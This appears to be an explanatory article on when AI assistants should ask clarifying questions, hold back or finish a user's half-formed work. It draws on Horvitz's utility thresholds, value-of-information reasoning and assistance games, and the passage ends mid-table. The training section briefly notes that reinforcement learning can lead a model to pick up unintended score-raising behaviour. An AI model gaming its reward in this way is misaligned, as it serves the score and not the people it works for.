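# When an AI assistant should hold back from completing a user's half-formed work

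## What half-formed work is and the four ways an assistant can respond

Half-formed work is work that a person brings to an AI assistant before they have fully stated it, decided it or carried it out. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text and computer code, to answer messages or work inside an editor. It can usually turn a few fragments into something that looks finished. Sometimes the user wants that, but at other times a question, a suggestion or silence would serve them better.

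Suppose a user has to speak at the retirement party of Ruth, a colleague who has worked for the same water company for 31 years. The user pastes two paragraphs into a chat. The first tells how the user met Ruth. The second is about the night a pumping station flooded, but it breaks off halfway. Below them are five rough notes: "31 yrs", "her spreadsheet", "merger??", "garden", "toast". Then the user types "help me with this".

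The request does not name a task. The user may want a whole speech, an edit of the two paragraphs, an order for the notes or just an opinion. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a work on testing and training assistants to ask questions, separates the task a user expects done from the details needed to do it. Some of its test requests keep every detail but remove the task, for example by replacing "summarize" with "work on". Leaving out either the task or the details makes a request underspecified, meaning that information the assistant needs to satisfy the user is missing or open to several readings. But half-formed work is a broader category than underspecified requests, because a user can explain clearly what they are doing and still not want someone else to finish it.

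### Four ways for work to be half-formed

The user may have made decisions they haven't mentioned. Perhaps the organiser has allowed three minutes, and "merger??" is a reminder to leave the merger out because the director who pushed it through will be in the room. The assistant can't tell this from the notes, but the user could explain it in ten seconds, so the natural response is to ask.

The user may also not have decided yet whether the speech should be funny, or whether the merger belongs in it. Asking "What tone would you like?" then gets an honest but unhelpful "not sure". *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. A formal draft feels wrong to the user, who asks for a "unique tone" but cannot say which. The next draft is too emotional and the one after it too distant. The user realises only after several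 more turns that they want something restrained but still revealing. For Ruth's speech, two contrasting openings would give an undecided user something to react to, and would take less work than a series of full drafts.

A different user has decided everything they care about. Their notes lay out the speech in order, and any competent wording will do. The assistant should write the speech, because questions would be a nuisance.

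Finally, doing the work may be the purpose. The user has joined a speaking club and is using Ruth's party to learn how to build a speech. Even a good finished text would defeat that purpose, while comments on the two paragraphs would still let the user practice.

The same goes for code. Suppose a programmer is writing code to find customer records that share an email address, and has stopped at the line that chooses which record to keep. The unfinished code could look identical in four situations that call for different responses. If the programmer's team has an unwritten rule to keep the newer record, the best response is a question. If the programmer hasn't thought about the choice, and might prefer to merge the records after noticing that the older one holds the phone number, a short list of options is best. If the records are throwaway test data, either choice is fine, and the assistant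 can write the missing lines. If the code is homework, a hint is best.

Designers of interactive systems already build for most of these situations. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed systems from 198 papers and sorted them by what each design assumes about the details a user leaves out. Some designs assume that the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, and these typically propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct. Others assume that the user has no answer yet but would accept some alternatives and reject others, and these tend to generate candidates. Where any reasonable choice would satisfy the user, designs often fill in a default or turn the open detail into a setting. None of the categories covers practice, which is unsurprising because the review included only systems that help produce an outcome. Ram and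 colleagues coded what each system assumes, so their work cannot show how often real users are undecided rather than merely brief.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave, notes that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but that this changes once they have said they would like to get better at it themselves. An assistant that treated every request as a lesson would therefore misjudge what many users want.

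A single document can also need more than one label. Ruth's speech can have a fixed length that the user forgot to mention, an undecided tone, and linking sentences that nobody will remember. It makes more sense to apply the four kinds to each decision point, a place where the user could reasonably go several ways, than to the whole document.

People also find it hard to tell whether someone has made a decision but not stated it, or has not made it yet. In a constructed case from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a manager asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account before Friday. The colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager says this is not what was needed but cannot say what was, and two exchanges later the request has become one for a short summary to use in a meeting. The proposed test is whether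 the person can state what they wanted when asked directly. The manager could not, so rewording the original request would not have helped. An assistant can apply this test only by asking, so it may have to ask a question before it learns that the user cannot answer.

Librarians faced this problem long before chat assistants. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the library director Robert Taylor described four levels of information need. It begins as a "visceral" need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. It becomes a "conscious" need that the person could describe in a rambling way, then a "formalized" need that they can state clearly. The librarian usually hears the "compromised" need, which the person has recast to suit what they think the library can deliver. A skilled librarian works backwards from there. In one of Taylor's examples, a request for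 a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Taylor relied on interviews with librarians and had no quantitative data, but his observation that people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it applies well to assistants. A user who has no idea what tone to choose may know exactly who will be in the room and what those people would hate.

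### Asking, waiting, partial help and completion

Asking means putting a clarifying question to the user about something the task depends on. For the speech, the assistant could ask, "How long do you have, and should the speech mention the merger?" The form of the question matters if the user is undecided. In the model of conversation that Kim and colleagues propose, asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help a user who knows only that a poem should include a pet, but a reply that mentions a cat can help them recognise that they want a cat.

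Waiting means adding nothing until the user has done more. For example, a user working in an editor that can suggest text after the cursor types "By midnight the water had reached the" and stops to think, and the assistant suggests nothing. Pure waiting is rare in a chat window because a message calls for some reply. The nearest equivalent is a reply such as "I'll comment on the whole flood story once you've finished it."

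Partial help supplies some of the work and leaves the rest to the user. It may be a next line, an outline, a set of options or a comment. For a speech, the assistant might say, "The flood story is your strongest material, so I'd open with it. You could close on the garden, or on the spreadsheet everyone still uses." The user still has to choose the ending and write the speech.

In completion, the assistant produces the whole work, including the parts the user has not stated or decided. It might write a speech that begins "Good evening, everyone. Thirty-one years ago, Ruth walked into the control room" and continues to the toast, deciding along the way what to do about the merger.

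Asking, waiting and partial help all count as holding back if the assistant could have produced the complete speech. In mixed-initiative systems, the person and the software share control over who acts next. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) note in *Position* that designers of these systems make a similar distinction, treating clarifying, suggesting and deferring as different types of contribution.

Real replies often mix these responses. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document about how its models should behave, allows any combination of asking for details, stating assumptions, making informed guesses and explaining what further information would improve the answer (OpenAI, 2025). When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the preferred reply assumes the city in New York, lists the colleges and invites a correction. When a developer wants code translated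 and asks for code only, the assistant should not stop to ask where the code will run. But when a user wants help writing a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI prefers questions about tone and shared memories to a generic card. The retirement speech closely resembles the card, but the user has supplied far more material, which strengthens the case for offering something along with the question.

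A mixed reply can still be a completion. Suppose the assistant writes the full speech and adds, "I assumed five minutes and left out the merger." The note makes those choices easy to find and reverse, which is plainly better than making them silently, but the user still gets a whole speech before deciding what kind they want. The same is true of a full draft followed by a question. An outline followed by a question combines partial help with asking, and leaves more for the user to decide.

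Holding back differs from refusing. An assistant that refuses will not do the task, usually because it would cause harm or break a rule, whereas one that asks about the merger is willing to write the speech and may do so in its next message. In an example from OpenAI, a user shares a photograph of a blurry pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The assistant should say that it cannot read the label and ask for the name of the medication, rather than reply "I can't answer that" or guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. Restraint can still look like failure to an observer, and Kaur and colleagues list as an open research question how evaluators should distinguish a justified decision to delay or abstain from indecision.

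Holding back also differs from admitting ignorance of a fact. The year of the flood is a fact, so if the speech needs it and the assistant doesn't know it, the assistant should look it up or say so. Whether the merger belongs in the speech depends on the user, and even perfect knowledge of the water company wouldn't help the assistant answer that. OpenAI's separate guideline on expressing uncertainty ranks a confident right answer first, no answer in the middle, and a confident wrong answer last. If the user hasn't decided what the speech should say, there may not yet be a right answer to rank.

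The same text can fit all four kinds of half-formed work, so an assistant has to choose a response without being sure which kind it is dealing with. One way to choose is to compare the expected utility of each response, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### How developers train assistants

What an assistant does with Ruth's speech depends heavily on its training. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In preference training, people then compare replies to the same message. A rater might compare a complete speech with a reply that asks how long the speech should be. The reply the rater prefers is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some methods adjust the model directly on these pairs to make replies like the chosen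 one more probable. Others first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and use its predictions as scores. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, point out that the established methods mainly use single-turn rewards, which score one reply at a time and give a model less reason to ask questions.

Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores. The model produces a reply, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's internal settings to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers can train a model this way without writing out ideal replies, but someone has to choose what earns a high score. The model can pick up any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour its developers did not intend. The score may come from a reward model, tests that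 code must pass, or another language model acting as judge. It can also cover an entire conversation. Wu and colleagues combine a measure of how well the final result meets the user's goal with a judge's rating of the interaction, and subtract a penalty for length.

A question about the length of the speech helps only after the user has answered and the assistant has used the answer, so scoring a conversation requires someone to reply. Training may also require several possible continuations from the same point. Hiring people for all of these would be slow and expensive, so developers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Wu and colleagues give theirs a goal and the conversation so far, and instruct it to reply in the style of the user's earlier messages.

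The design of the simulator determines which kinds of half-formed work an assistant meets in training. Kim and colleagues observe that earlier simulated users, including the one in *CollabLLM*, have hidden but fully formed goals, so they represent people who know what they want but have not said it. Their own simulated user starts with a few broad wishes and can state more specific ones only after the assistant's replies bring them out. They acknowledge that they simplify by having wishes only become more specific and by letting nothing outside the conversation affect them. When they checked 75 conversations with real people for changes of mind, they found a genuine reversal of preference in four. Other simulators vary the user's patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training with simulated users who will answer only a limited number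 of questions, and the assistant does not know the limit in advance. The user from the speaking club is harder to accommodate, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues include in their rewards any measure of how much of the work the user did.

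## Choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) compared expected utilities for LookOut, a scheduling assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. Researchers still build on this approach.

When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or arrange a meeting. Depending on the result, it left the user alone, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in from the text of the message. If a colleague had written yesterday, "Can we meet tomorrow at three?", LookOut would put the meeting under today's date. The user could edit the entry before saving it.

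The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort messages into categories. LookOut's classifier was first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and it kept learning from its user's behavior. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved it as another example of a message that called for scheduling.

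### From a probability to a threshold

Horvitz reduces the decision to four outcomes. The user either has the goal of scheduling something or doesn't, and in each case the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, given the text of the message, then:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

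expected utility of not acting = p × u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(no act, no goal)

On a graph with p along the bottom, both are straight lines. The line for acting rises, because help is more likely to be welcome as p grows. The line for not acting normally falls. They cross at the threshold probability, which Horvitz calls p*, and the program should act only when p is higher than that. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for p gives:

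p* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / [u(act, goal) − u(act, no goal) − u(no act, goal) + u(no act, no goal)]

In the formula for p*, the numerator is the loss from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user doesn't want the action. The denominator is that loss plus the gain from acting when the user does want it. If the loss and the gain are equal, p* is 0.5. If the loss is four times the gain, p* is 0.8.

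In the example of the email about meeting at three, we can invent some utilities. Opening a filled-in appointment scores 1 if the user wants it and 0 if they don't, because the calendar then covers what they were reading. Doing nothing scores 0.3 if the user wanted help and has to make the appointment by hand, and 0.9 if they didn't. Compared with doing nothing, acting therefore gains 0.7 if the user wants help and loses 0.9 if they don't. This makes p* 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56, so the program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is 50%.

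### Adding a question

LookOut could also ask. Asking has its own pair of utilities, one for a user who has the goal and one for a user who doesn't, so it adds a third straight line to the graph. Horvitz expects this line to be flatter than the line for acting, because a needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, and someone who wanted the appointment would rather get it without being asked.

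Suppose asking scores 0.8 if the user wants help and 0.7 if they don't.

| Response | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected utility at p = 0.2 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Doing nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Asking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The same reasoning now gives two thresholds. Asking is worse than doing nothing by 0.2 if the user doesn't want help and better by 0.5 if they do, so asking is the better choice once p passes 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Acting is worse than asking by 0.7 if the user doesn't want help and better by only 0.2 if they do, so acting is the better choice once p passes 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. Between 0.29 and 0.78, the program should ask. The old threshold of 0.56 no longer matters, because asking is better than both alternatives there.

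Sometimes asking is never the best choice. If the user is concentrating hard and any interruption is unwelcome, asking might score only 0.55 and 0.45. It would then beat doing nothing only above 0.64 and beat acting only below 0.5, and no value of p satisfies both. The program should go back to the single threshold of 0.56 and never ask. A quick way to test for this is to calculate the expected utility of asking at the value of p where acting and doing nothing are equal. If asking scores lower there, it can't be the best choice at any other value, because moving p in either direction increases the lead of one of the other two options.

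### What moves the thresholds

Horvitz points out that the utilities depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more damage when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. On a large screen, the window may not cover anything important, so the threshold falls. Hurry changes the score for doing nothing when the user wants an appointment, because a rushed user suffers more from having to make it by hand. If that score falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold between acting and doing nothing drops from 0.56 to 0.5.

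An assistant can act with less certainty when its mistakes are easy to undo. If the user can remove an unwanted appointment with one keystroke, acting wrongly might score 0.5 instead of 0, and acting would then beat asking from p = 0.5 upwards instead of from 0.78. If acting wrongly scored 0.7, the same as an unwanted question, asking would have no advantage left. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also holds that acting directly may be best when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. But the user has to notice the mistake first. An appointment on the wrong day takes a second to delete but may go unnoticed until somebody misses the meeting, so its score should reflect that risk as well as the effort of deleting it.

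The probability also changes as the assistant gathers evidence. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that account for their own uncertainty, describes a home assistant that adjusts the lights itself in situations where it has often observed the user's preference, but only suggests the change in new situations.

Horvitz's paper lists twelve design principles, and several of them improve the numbers in the formula. One is to let users start and stop a service directly. LookOut kept an icon on the screen, so a user it had wrongly left alone could get help with a click. That makes silence less harmful, so the program can hold back more often. Another is to limit the harm from poor guesses. If the user ignored one of LookOut's questions, the animated character that had asked it made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Letting users refine a result makes a roughly correct guess more useful,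 and continuing to learn from users improves the estimate of p. Horvitz also recommends weighing the value of asking about important uncertainties against the risk of bothering someone needlessly, timing help to suit the user's attention, and "doing less" but doing it correctly when the program is unsure.

### Lumiere and the Office Assistant

Some of these ideas came from Lumiere, an earlier Microsoft project that began in 1993 and tried to infer what users of the Excel spreadsheet program needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a study in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually uncertain. Bad advice was harmful because users took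 it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts then took this as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more advice in the same wrong direction. With practice they became more cautious, broke advice into small steps and used phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It monitored user behavior, such as searching through several menus, undoing a recent action or pausing after a burst of activity, to estimate what the user needed and how likely they were to want help at that moment. When the likelihood of wanting help passed a threshold, a small window offered assistance. The user could adjust the threshold with a "volume control" in the window. If the user didn't interact with the window, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared.

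Horvitz's group showed the prototype to Microsoft's Office division in January 1994. Three years later, a descendant shipped in Office 97 as the Office Assistant, whose default character was the paperclip known as Clippy. It covered thousands of goals, far more than the prototype, but kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a few recent actions. Horvitz and colleagues report that it also left out the threshold, and did not use the likelihood that someone needed help, or the expected utility of offering it, to decide when to step in. It showed the results of its inference only when the user asked for them.

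People remember Clippy for interrupting. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on the Office team, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that typing "Dear", a name and a return at the top of a new document made Clippy offer help with writing a letter. Sinofsky calls this "really *the* mistake". The trigger was a fixed pattern, so somebody writing their hundredth letter got the same offer as a beginner. Accepting the offer was not much better than being interrupted, because it opened what Sinofsky describes as an incredibly complicated series of options, most of which went unused. In Horvitz's terms, acting had a low utility even when the user had the goal of writing a letter.

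The people involved disagree about the cause of the failure. According to Sinofsky, the Microsoft researcher behind the probabilistic work later told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of it. Sinofsky replies that both teams were responsible, and that the technology of the time could not handle so many commands and possible decisions. The letter offer's fixed trigger supports the researcher's view, because users could have made the offer appear less often if they had been able to raise its threshold. But Lumiere's prototype had handled 40 goals, and its estimates might not have been reliable across thousands.

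People disliked more than the Assistant's timing. In the thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz found that users' responses to such a character were also affected by its labels, its appearance and behaviour such as telling jokes. Reviewers almost universally panned the Assistant, though Microsoft was still getting affectionate letters about it years later, as Sinofsky noted in an earlier post, *More about learning from the past*. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would ship with Clippy turned off by default because, it said, the software was now easy enough to use without it. The episode is weak evidence about Horvitz's rule, because the product that failed didn't use that rule.

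### Applying the rule to Ruth's speech

The user with the retirement speech has asked for help, so if the goal is "wants help", p is close to 1 and the assistant should act under the rule. But the goal has to be narrower to determine what the assistant should do. If it is "wants a finished speech", the assistant might put p at 0.5.

Knowing the probability that a user wants a finished speech still isn't enough to choose the best response, because the users who don't want one differ in what they need. Suppose writing the speech has a utility of 1 for a user who wants it finished, 0.3 for one who is still deciding what it should be, and 0.1 for one who is practising speechwriting. Asking what kind of help they want has utilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7. If half of users want a finished speech and the rest are undecided, writing it has an expected utility of 0.65 and asking has 0.60, so writing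 is better. If the rest are practising instead, writing falls to 0.55 and asking rises to 0.75, so asking is better.

Scheduling mostly avoids this problem. Someone reading an email either wants the calendar or doesn't, and whether they open it shows which. But a user who accepts a full speech may have wanted one all along, or may be going along with what appeared on the screen, much as the Excel users followed bad advice.

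Expected utility can handle several possible goals. The assistant lists them, gives each a probability, and adds up the probability-weighted utilities for each response. The user might want practice, in which case a finished speech has low utility, or might be happy with any competent wording. If the user hasn't mentioned that the speech must leave out the merger, the assistant can give that goal a probability too, and ask about it. The calculation gets longer, and a single threshold no longer summarises it.

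Horvitz's rule is harder to apply to an undecided user. If they haven't decided whether the speech should be funny, they don't yet have a preference whose probability the assistant could estimate. The assistant could instead estimate whether they would prefer a funny speech after seeing some openings. But their preference may then depend on which openings it shows them, and the rule treats the goal as fixed while the program chooses what to do.

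The other difficulty is choosing the utilities, since nobody can look up how bad an unwanted speech is on a scale from 0 to 1. LookOut came with default values that users could change. Horvitz also lets designers or users who don't want to think about utilities set the thresholds directly. A threshold set this way still implies a judgement about harms and benefits. For example, if the alternative is doing nothing, someone who tells a program to act only when it is 80% sure is treating an unwanted action as four times as bad as a wanted one is good.

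Approximate numbers are often sufficient, because the best response is clear when p is far from a threshold, and when p is near a threshold the options are so close in value that a wrong choice does little harm. But people may not know in advance what threshold would suit them. Bowen Hui (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, notes that most methods ask users to judge hypothetical scenarios, and found that users better understood the help's uncertain outcomes and its value over a series of steps when they could experience it. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust when the user starts to concentrate or runs short of time. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003), in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, describe a later system that stored a separate cost of interruption for each state of attention. Users could adjust the default costs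 with sliders, and the team was still working on easier ways for users to express their preferences.

Systems built on language models need the same judgements. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) presents a controller that predicts, for each action an agent could take, the chance of success, the burden on the user of interacting and the risk of a critical error. It then combines these predictions using a predefined utility function. Training improves the predictions, but a person still has to decide how many extra questions are worth asking to avoid one critical error. *PRISM* (2026), which covers assistants that offer help unprompted, criticises the ad hoc thresholds that many current systems rely on.

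*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting with something the user can reject (such as a draft), and acting on the outside world. Its utility function gives separate weights to interruption, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy, and counts long-term benefits that the user endorses. It treats permission as a separate requirement, outside this function. An assistant must not send the finished speech to the party's organiser without authorisation, however confident it is that the user would like it sent, though it may ask.

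Setting thresholds directly is therefore a workable, if rough, way to settle who supplies the utilities, but it doesn't answer the objection about the goal. Even if the user tells the assistant to write only when it is at least 80% sure, somebody still has to specify what it should be sure of, and the user doesn't yet know what tone Ruth's speech should have.

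## What a clarifying question is worth

Horvitz's thresholds depend on a score for asking, which somebody has to choose. But a question is useful mainly because of what the assistant does with the answer, so part of that score can be calculated. The value of information is how much the assistant can expect an answer to improve its next action. Statisticians and decision theorists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an AI agent's decision to pause mid-task and ask a question as a special case of it.

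Suppose the user with the retirement speech wants either a light toast or a formal tribute. Going by the notes, the assistant puts the probability of a toast at 0.6 and of a tribute at 0.4. The right draft is worth 1. The wrong one is worth 0.2, because the user could still rescue the flood story from it. If the assistant has to write something now, it should write the toast:

expected utility of the toast = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

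The tribute would score only 0.52. If the assistant asks which one the user wants and gets a truthful answer, it can write the right draft in either case and score 1. The value of information is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the user of reading and answering it is less than 0.32.

With more possible answers, the calculation becomes:

value of information = (value of the best action after each answer, weighted by the probability of that answer and summed) − value of the best action now

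*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for assistants. At each turn, the assistant works out the value of every question it might ask and subtracts the burden of asking it. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question valuable. If the toast had a probability of 0.9, writing it at once would be worth 0.92 and the question only 0.08. The question would also be worth 0.08 if the probability stayed at 0.6 but the wrong draft were worth 0.8, nearly as much as the right one.

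The user's answer may also be unreliable. If it points to the right draft only 80% of the time, writing after the answer is worth 0.84, and the value of the question falls to 0.16. An answer that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because the assistant could do equally well by writing a toast without asking. The question's value also halves to 0.16 if there is an even chance that the user will reply "not sure".

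The value of information is never negative before subtracting the burden of asking, provided the assistant updates its probabilities correctly and can still do everything it could have done before. At worst, it can ignore the answer. T. Duy Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also point out that an assistant gains nothing from a question if it will do the same thing whatever the user says.

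The value of a clarifying question also depends on its wording. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user has a table of tax figures for 2018 and 2019 and wants to know the "operating loss carryforward". One model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives the wrong figure. A model trained to ask better questions asks which period the user means, learns that it is the end of 2019, and gives the right figure. Both questions took one turn, but only the one about the period got the missing information.

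### When the user can correct a draft

The speech example so far assumes that the conversation ends with the draft. In a real chat, the user can reply "no, something more formal" and get another draft. If a correction always leads to the right draft, asking first and writing first both end with a draft worth 1, and they differ only in effort.

Suppose a clarifying question puts a burden of 0.1 on the user. Writing the toast first adds no burden if the user wanted a toast. If they wanted a tribute, which has a probability of 0.4, they have to read the toast and reject it. For a long draft, that burden might be 0.5, so writing first has an expected burden of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and asking is better. For a sketch of four or five lines, it might be 0.1, so the expected burden is only 0.04, and the assistant should write the sketch.

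The two options break even at a burden of 0.25. A more confident assistant can reasonably make a longer first attempt. If the probability of a toast were 0.9, even the long draft would have an expected loss of only 0.05.

This example gives one reason to prefer partial help, such as a short sketch, to a question. The user finds out what the assistant has in mind with little effort, and if the guess was right, they already have a start on the speech. But the calculation assumes that the user will notice a wrong draft and say so, and that reading it won't change what they want.

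### Why reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many systems choose questions by how much uncertainty the answer should remove. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when the assistant is sure and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely. A question's expected information gain is how much its answer would reduce entropy on average. *CLARINET* (2024) chooses questions this way to identify the item a user is searching for.

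For the speech, asking "toast or tribute?" has an expected information gain of 0.97 bits. The assistant could also ask, "Will you read it from paper or from your phone?" If both are equally likely, that question has an expected gain of 1 bit, so an assistant that maximises information gain would ask it first. But the assistant would write the same speech either way, so the question's value of information is zero.

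In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), Rao and Daumé ranked questions about incomplete posts by the expected utility of their answers, measured as how much more complete an answer would make the post. A question about a missing detail could therefore score well even if the answer made no difference to the reply.

Information gain is still the right measure for some jobs. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, an article in the American Economic Review, calls a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in some decision problem. Information gain passes that test. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it equals the value of information when questions carry no penalty and the assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the user's true intent. It therefore suits an assistant whose whole job is to guess what the user means. An assistant writing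 a speech, however, needs to know only the parts of the user's intent that affect the speech.

Measures of uncertainty also don't account for what is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested this with two versions of the game 20 Questions. In one, a model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it had to identify one of 15 medical conditions, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The penalty per question was the same in both. In the medical cases, a model using the value-of-information rule kept asking questions for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

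The rule did well overall, but poorly when the penalty for asking a question was high. Dong and colleagues ran the two games together on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the rule with the best of several alternatives, each tuned separately for each penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. At 0.10, the rule scored 1.38 and a confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, worse than the score of 0 for never asking. Inaccurate probabilities may partly explain these results. The rule relied on the model's own estimates, which were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, and errors in those estimates distort the calculated value of a question.

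### Assistance games

These calculations assume the user only answers questions. Real users also choose what to tell an assistant, partly because they expect it to act on what they say. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game.

The game starts with a random draw of reward parameters, θ, which represent what the human wants. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how probable each possible value is. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act and observe each other's action. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it, without a separate reward for asking questions.

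In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. A human working alone would make two staples. But if the robot interprets that choice as a strong preference for staples, it will make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A user who types "keep it light" above their notes is doing something similar, making a small effort that is worthwhile only because the assistant will act on it.

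Assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal plan needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about θ, which makes these games much easier than cooperative games in general. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning is still too slow to do while a robot is working. Its short-range method gives exact solutions for a class of problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that, under a widely held assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best joint strategy's reward in the long run.

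Approximate solutions can still be useful. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 designs. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The team got better results by training a neural network to predict the design and the player's next move, and using those predictions to search ahead.

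In a study with real players, each person built the same house alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. The new assistant could not send messages, so it had to learn by watching the players and from their corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and the player had to break only one block before it removed the other extra blocks.

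### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Conversation is harder to handle than Minecraft, because nobody can list everything a user might mean or say. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deal with this by prompting a language model to supply a few examples of each. Their method is called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, and needs no extra training. At each turn it goes through five steps:

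1. The model writes several hypotheses about the user's intent and scores how well each one fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve a user with each intent. The weighted average of these ratings, minus the cost of the message, is the immediate value of acting.
3. If the user can reply with a correction, the model simulates what a user with each intent would say and how good the next answer would then be. REVOIR adds this later value to the value of acting, in proportion to the chance of a correction, which it estimates as 1 minus the largest weight.
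4. The model proposes several questions. For each one, it simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average rating, minus the costs, is the value of asking.
5. If the best question has a higher value than acting, REVOIR asks it. Otherwise it acts.

For the speech, the hypotheses might be "a light toast", with a weight of 0.6, and "a formal tribute", with a weight of 0.4. Under REVOIR, the chance of a correction would then be 0.4, the same as in the worked example.

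The first experiment penalized messages by length. There was no penalty up to a word limit, and above the limit the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 50 words for the user, a 75-word reply had a penalty of 0.5. A short question therefore has no penalty, however badly it interrupts someone.

### Ambiguous questions and breakfast preferences

The first experiment used questions with several reasonable readings. "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film, in which Edmund Gwenn played the part, or to the 1994 remake with Richard Attenborough. A simulated user had one reading in mind. The assistant could ask up to ten clarifying questions, and another language model graded its final answer from 0 to 1. In one version the conversation ended when the assistant answered, while in the other the user could then send up to five corrections.

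Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives. One was ReAct, a common method that prompts a model to reason briefly before choosing its next action. Another asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a set level. A third was a copy of REVOIR that maximised information gain. The table gives average results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. REVOIR and its information-gain copy had the same word limits.

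| Method | Questions (no corrections) | Score | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
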